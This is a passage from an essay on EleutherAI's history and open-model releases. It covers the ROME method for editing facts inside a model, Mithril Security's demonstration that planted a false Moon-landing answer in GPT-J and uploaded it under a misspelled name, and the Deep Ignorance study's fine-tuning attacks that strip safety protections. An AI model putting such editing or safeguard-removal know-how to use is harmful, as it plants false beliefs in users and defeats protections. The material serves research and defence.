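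EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Biderman as executive director and head of research, Huebner as head of alignment and Purohit as head of engineering. The institute's funders included Stability AI, CoreWeave and Friedman, who had also funded Conjecture, the alignment company Leahy left to found. Leahy and Black formally stepped down as leaders at this point, almost a year after Conjecture's launch, and Leahy joined the institute's board.

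EleutherAI said that doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour week was unsustainable for most people, and announced that more than twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research. It did not quite say that all of them worked for the institute, though The Decoder read it that way, and some may have had other employers. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still works mainly through its public Discord server, but asks people who are only learning about AI research to watch rather than take part. Biderman was still writing for EleutherAI in July 2025.

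Purohit's career may be the best example of what the old server could do for someone. He arrived with no job in the field and no interest in AI safety, and within three years he was head of engineering at EleutherAI, by then an institute that studied how models work. Because he stayed there, he would not count as someone who left for an alignment job.

### Did four out of five go into alignment?

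In 2022, Leahy said that four of the five core people who changed jobs because of EleutherAI had gone into alignment, but he did not name them. The accuracy of this claim matters because the interviewer treated these career changes as one of the group's main benefits and put their value at between 25% and 100% of the harm done by the GPT-3 paper.

Three of the four must be Leahy, Black and Gao, and Ben Wang is almost certainly the exception. The fourth could be one of the other EleutherAI members who joined Conjecture at the start. It could also be Castricato, if Leahy counted RLHF as alignment research, though his doubts about the technique make this less likely. The claim is plausible and consistent with the known careers.

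The share who went into alignment also depends heavily on who counts as "core". Of the 15 people in the early cohort, four are known to have taken new jobs by mid-2022, three of them in alignment. Adding one more person would make it three or four out of five. Adding Castricato and Crowson, who were important to the server but did not create its first language models, would make it three out of six, or four out of six if RLHF is generously counted as alignment work. If "core" included everyone Stability AI hired to work on images, alignment researchers would probably be a minority.

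Three of the 15 people in the cohort, or 20%, are known to have moved into alignment. This is a minimum, because some of the eight people whose careers remain unchecked may have done so too. Unlike Leahy's figure, it includes people who kept their old jobs or stayed with EleutherAI. His figure describes what a few leaders did when they left, so it gives little idea of what a typical volunteer went on to do.

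Leahy, Black and Gao, the three early members known to have moved into work on AI risk, were all still doing it in their latest known posts, one in political advocacy, one in government and one at a company. But they are also the server's three founders, which weakens the case that EleutherAI drew them into the field. Leahy had taken advice from a MIRI researcher a year before the server existed, and Gao was publishing ideas about alignment by 2021. Leahy did clearly gain skill from the server. He said most of his knowledge came from building large models there, and that this experience had been instrumental in setting up Conjecture.

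Black, the engineer who led the training of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, left little public record of any views on alignment from his time on the server, but he then spent his career on safety. He may have been worried about advanced AI from the beginning and been too busy training models to write about it. If he was not, he is the best evidence among the founders for Leahy's claim that people who came to build large models could end up working to make them safe.

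## What the releases led to and how members later judged them

EleutherAI's members had predicted that their models would help safety researchers a great deal and that misuse of them would add little to the harm GPT-3 had already done. By the end of 2022 there was some evidence on both predictions, but not enough to settle the argument.

### Editing a model's facts

When Leahy defended GPT-J in 2022, one of his main examples was an interpretability paper from David Bau's computer science lab at Northeastern University. Bau's group wanted to find out where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and whether they could change it.

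The researchers ran a model three times on the words "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run it answered "Seattle", and they saved the numbers it calculated along the way. In the second they added random noise to the numbers that represented "Space Needle", and the model no longer answered "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored the saved numbers piece by piece, to see which pieces brought "Seattle" back. Much of the effect came from the feedforward parts of the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.

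The group then treated one feedforward table of numbers, *W*, as a place to look things up. If the list of numbers *k* stands for the subject, *Wk* is what the table returns about it. To make it return a new answer *v*, they replaced *W* with, in simplified form,

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this new table by *k* gives exactly *v*. The full version includes a correction so that the edit disturbs other facts less. The researchers could use such an edit to make a model write as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

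Nobody could do this through GPT-3's API, because every step involves reading or changing numbers inside the model. But the group did much of the work on GPT-2 and used GPT-J to check that the method also worked on a larger model. That partly supports the alignment researchers who had told Leahy GPT-2 would be enough. EleutherAI's models were more important to a follow-up study, in which the group changed thousands of facts at once in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

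The technique also had an obvious misuse. In 2023, as a warning, the company Mithril Security used it to make GPT-J give a false answer about the first person on the Moon while otherwise behaving normally. The company then uploaded the altered model under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name.

Leahy's other example was Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit that used GPT-Neo models in its work. The released models were useful even to people who had urged restraint, as one of Redwood's founders, Buck Shlegeris, had persuaded Leahy in 2019 to withhold his copy of GPT-2. Shlegeris had argued for respecting other developers' pauses, which was consistent with his organisation using a model that was already public.

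GPT-J was not designed for this kind of research. By late 2022, other groups had released larger open models, so EleutherAI felt free to stop competing on size and turn to the studies it had always wanted such models for. The main result was its Pythia models. In a 2023 podcast quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, Biderman explained that every Pythia model was trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers can therefore study when a model memorises a passage by comparing versions from before and after it was trained on that passage, and can repeat the comparison at several sizes. This research did not require models near the frontier, so the best scientific argument for open weights applied to the models that were least worrying to release.

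### GPT-4chan

The best-known misuse of GPT-J came from Yannic Kilcher, the YouTuber on whose Discord server Shivanshu Purohit had first heard of EleutherAI. Kilcher trained GPT-J further on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board known for racism and extremism on the anonymous forum 4chan, and called the result GPT-4chan. Other researchers had already published the posts.

In June 2022 Kilcher let the model post on /pol/ by itself without telling the board's users, most of whom did not realise they were arguing with a program. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion, and the company first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. More than 300 people working in technology signed a petition condemning what Kilcher had done.

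EleutherAI had warned against using GPT-J without supervision, but that did not stop Kilcher. Hugging Face could remove GPT-4chan from its site but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. If Kilcher had used GPT-3 instead, OpenAI could have closed his account.

The direct damage was probably small, since /pol/ had plenty of hateful posts before the bot arrived. The case is more useful as a test of EleutherAI's 2021 argument that the most dangerous users could build or buy their own models anyway. Kilcher was a skilled enthusiast who wanted to see what would happen, not a government or a criminal gang, and a free model made his experiment much easier. Somebody with worse intentions could have quietly done the same on a board where hateful posts would have stood out more.

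Researchers name the models they use in their papers, but spammers and fraudsters have good reason to hide theirs, so a count of known cases will overstate the benefits of a release compared with its harms.

### The Pile and the speed of AI development

The fear of acceleration is even harder to test. AI21, Meta and others trained models on the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. Black and colleagues argued that the leading companies were far ahead of EleutherAI, and mentioned a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies were ahead, but Microsoft and Nvidia had trained that model partly on data from the Pile.

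Whether the Pile brought powerful AI closer depends on what these companies would have done without it. They could have paid their own staff to collect similar text. If that had taken two months, and a company was waiting three months for chips anyway, the Pile would have saved it money without getting the model finished any sooner. If the company had everything except the data, the Pile would have let it finish the model two months earlier. Outsiders rarely know which was the case, and many companies no longer say what they train on.

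EleutherAI also came close to a discovery that mattered more to capabilities than its data did. The group had planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile once, about 300 billion tokens. The model was still improving at the end, so members began a second pass and stopped at 400 billion, or 20 tokens for every parameter. This was about the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended a few months later, but EleutherAI had reached it by accident and did not recognise its significance at the time. Chinchilla showed that laboratories had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computing.

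The group had left its training charts public, so anyone watching could have seen the same improvement. There is no sign that anyone drew the conclusion from them. Still, Leahy's policy of withholding dangerous ideas while working in the open has a weakness, because people can only decide to keep a discovery quiet once they have noticed it.

### Trazzi's estimate

After interviewing Leahy in 2022, Michaël Trazzi tried to add up the effects of everything EleutherAI had done. He was answering a LessWrong reader who suspected that Leahy kept choosing whatever would raise his status, and who later retracted the comment. Trazzi thought numbers would be more useful than guesses about motives. He took the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as one unit and gave each effect a range he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Negative numbers mean harm.

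| Effect | Low end | High end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Models EleutherAI might release later | −1 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Core members' moves into alignment | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
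| Interesting alignment researchers in present methods | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Giving both groups a place to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** | **1.14** |

Trazzi concluded that there was an 80% chance the total lay between −1 and 3.275, so EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm. He admitted that adding the ends of ranges is not a valid way to calculate probabilities. The total would reach −1 only if all eight effects fell at the bad end of their ranges, which is unlikely if they are independent.

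If the effects are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the distances from each midpoint to the end of its range combine by squaring, adding and taking the square root:

√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The 80% range is then 1.14 ± 0.84, or about 0.3 to 2.0, and the chance that EleutherAI did net harm is about 4%. Trazzi's wider range would be correct only if all eight effects were perfectly correlated, and the chance of net harm would then be about 25%.

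The truth is probably somewhere in between, because several of the effects are linked. For instance, most of the benefits in the table would be large or small together, depending on how good the server was at persuading engineers to care about alignment. But a better formula would not make the estimate reliable, because nobody measured any of the numbers that go into it.

The result also depends on what one counts. A place where both groups can talk is valuable largely because it changes people's interests and careers, which Trazzi had already counted separately. The known core members who moved into alignment were the three founders, and at least one of them had been interested in it before the server existed. Leaving out both the meeting place and the core members' move into alignment lowers the midpoint from 1.14 to −0.06, which removes the apparent benefit.

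Trazzi's midpoint estimates for the Pile and GPT-J, the releases people argued about, are both negative. All the benefit he estimates comes from conversations and career changes. Taken literally, this implies that members should have kept the server and released neither. That may not have been possible, since people joined because members were building things and giving them away.

### Ofer's reply

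Trazzi had also defended the members by describing the project from their point of view. He said nobody had expected a hobby to become a server with thousands of people. Once it was "on the rails", he argued, they had little choice, because they could hardly delete the server or tell people who had worked hard for months not to publish after all.

A reader called Ofer quoted this passage back to him. Ofer thought it captured a kind of process that can contribute to human-made existential risks. People start something small that seems harmless, and by the time it might be dangerous, stopping would disappoint everyone who has worked on it. EleutherAI's history fits this description quite well, since by January 2021 the group had promised CoreWeave that it would publish the weights of a model it had not yet trained.

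Like Shlegeris's argument in 2019, Ofer's objection applies even if GPT-J did no harm. It also suggests an answer to Trazzi's question, that the group should decide before starting what would make it stop. EleutherAI stated its limits only later and never came close to them.

### Leahy's changing view

Leahy said in the same 2022 interview that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake". He did not think it was, because of the research it had made possible and what he had learned from building it, but he said people who disagreed were not being unreasonable. A year earlier, EleutherAI had called itself "quite certain" about releasing such models.

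He still objected when people described Conjecture as a sign that he had changed his mind. One overview of alignment groups included a phrase suggesting that his beliefs had changed. After he had stopped leading EleutherAI, he reminded its writer that the server, too, had held back some discoveries, and the writer removed the phrase.

He had become more cautious about publishing. He compared Conjecture's rule of not publishing by default to wearing a seat belt. He expected most results to be harmless and the company to release them, but even work meant to make a model safer might suddenly make it several times more efficient, and nobody can take back a published idea. He also wanted employees to be able to ask for secrecy without hurting their careers. He had heard secondhand that DeepMind's safety researchers wanted to keep the Chinchilla result private and met strong resistance from colleagues.

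Over the next few years Leahy moved away from two of his arguments for openness. One was that interpretability researchers needed open models. In a 2023 talk at MIT he argued that interpretability would by default probably be "net dangerous", since understanding how a model works can also help people make it stronger. If he was right, the research he had cited the year before in defence of GPT-J might count partly against releasing the model.

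The other was that halting technology is nearly impossible, which he had written in the Pile paper. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy later argued that competition does not remove a builder's responsibility, because builders can choose to stop and governments can help them coordinate. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 2026 he wanted governments to agree on a monitored international ban on superintelligent AI. He also worried that people could copy an openly released powerful model and remove its safeguards.

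These positions are not strictly inconsistent with releasing GPT-J, which was far weaker than GPT-4. But someone who believes in 2026 that governments can stop AI development has less reason to accept the 2021 claim that holding back was futile.

In March 2026 Leahy wrote a retrospective on Conjecture. Buteau's summary of it describes money troubles, a turn towards commercial products in 2025 and a conclusion that institutions had fallen behind technology. The summary also repeats his old complaint that EleutherAI, as a volunteer group, could not sustain safety research. It includes no new judgment of GPT-J.

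### Belrose and Biderman on openness

Nora Belrose, who joined in 2022, after the releases, was more enthusiastic about openness than Leahy was. She came because a friend told her about the interpretability research. In EleutherAI's second retrospective, she wrote that too many people concerned about alignment thought open models and open publication were bad for the world because they either sped up AI or helped the wrong people. She disagreed "pretty strongly". She valued EleutherAI as the most transparent organisation working on alignment and interpretability, and said she could not have done her research without its computing power and volunteers.

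Belrose's experience is good evidence that an open group can help a newcomer do research. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because open research can benefit someone and still bring danger closer. She was giving a short testimonial, so she did not try to answer that objection.

In a June 2023 podcast, Biderman said, "In a sense, we got really lucky, because it wasn't that dangerous", presumably about the early large models. Her account is much humbler than EleutherAI's in 2021, when the group presented the safety of such models as something it could be confident about in advance.

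By August 2026 she was saying that if the only goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should develop frontier models, "just full stop". She had expected fast progress for years, but it had still surprised her. She thought the way to make the world safer was to make AI systems less agentic, meaning less able to pursue tasks on their own. In the same podcast, Buteau quotes her as seeing no reason to believe wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, at least in cybersecurity.

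Biderman can hold both opinions because building a more powerful model and sharing an existing one are separate decisions. A person may wish nobody had built a system and still think that, once it exists, more than a few companies should be allowed to study it. Her advocacy for open research, including her statement to a US Senate forum, is consistent with this. Her claim about cybersecurity needs more support, however. Even if it holds "in the long run," there could first be a bad period in which attackers adopt new tools before defenders have repaired old systems.

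Leo Gao and Sid Black do not seem to have published later judgments of GPT-Neo or GPT-J, and their subsequent work offers only hints of their views. Black's 2026 experiments at the AI Security Institute used open-weight models from Alibaba, so he was still benefiting from other people's releases. Gao joined a company that keeps its most powerful models closed, but this does not mean he endorses that policy.

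### Safer open models

EleutherAI's recent work continues the early server's interests in both open-source development and alignment. After the Common Pile, its openly licensed dataset, EleutherAI ran a Summer of Open AI Research and published a short retrospective on the program in May 2026. GPT-4chan had made it clear that anyone with a model's weights can retrain the model, and EleutherAI's largest recent safety project took up that problem.

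Companies usually make a model safe after its main training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by disrupting its handling of certain topics, but the dangerous knowledge often remains in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo the existing protections. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, including Biderman, tried leaving the knowledge out from the start. The idea had long intrigued Biderman, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

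The researchers chose biological weapons as their test case. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology that is harmless in itself, such as how certain viruses mutate, and did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether the remaining documents were about the unwanted subject, so that a harmless article that mentioned pathogens could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

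They then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-J. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained for equally long.

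The models' knowledge was hard to test with multiple-choice questions, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% of them right, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second test that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options.

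The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple choice, but clearly below the unfiltered model. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less biology knowledge than the unfiltered one. This was more than ten times the resistance shown by the best methods applied after training. Those methods also failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a harmless user could have removed the protection by accident. The same training did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge.

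This is a real improvement, but the researchers tested only up to 10,000 steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics chips and used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. A determined attacker could use more computing time and more text, provided they could find enough suitable text.

The researchers also found that a filtered model could answer correctly when given a passage containing the answer, which more filtering cannot prevent. A model connected to a search engine might find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped when passages were supplied, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone able to search for the information hardly needs the model. They also tried teaching the models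 false biology, which did not help and often raised the models' scores.

Filtering GPT-J's original data would not have stopped GPT-4chan, because Kilcher wanted a model to imitate people's attitudes and supplied millions of examples himself. Filtering is suited to keeping out knowledge that is specialised, rare and hard to gather.

It also departs from what EleutherAI believed in 2021. Leahy wanted a model to learn everything about evil and become good anyway, and he and Biderman had argued that a model is broken if reading bad text makes it dangerous. Four years later, Biderman was helping to remove text because a model might learn from it. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a model with excellent values could still explain virology to a user with bad intentions. But in their earlier argument, Leahy and Biderman focused on the model's character and gave little consideration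 to what other people might do with the weights.

The researchers published the code and models, including the one trained on unfiltered text, so that others could compare them. This was in keeping with the old server's culture, and reasonable for models too weak to compete with the best of their size. However, the safeguard protects only models whose developers choose to use it, and developers can still release models trained on unfiltered text.
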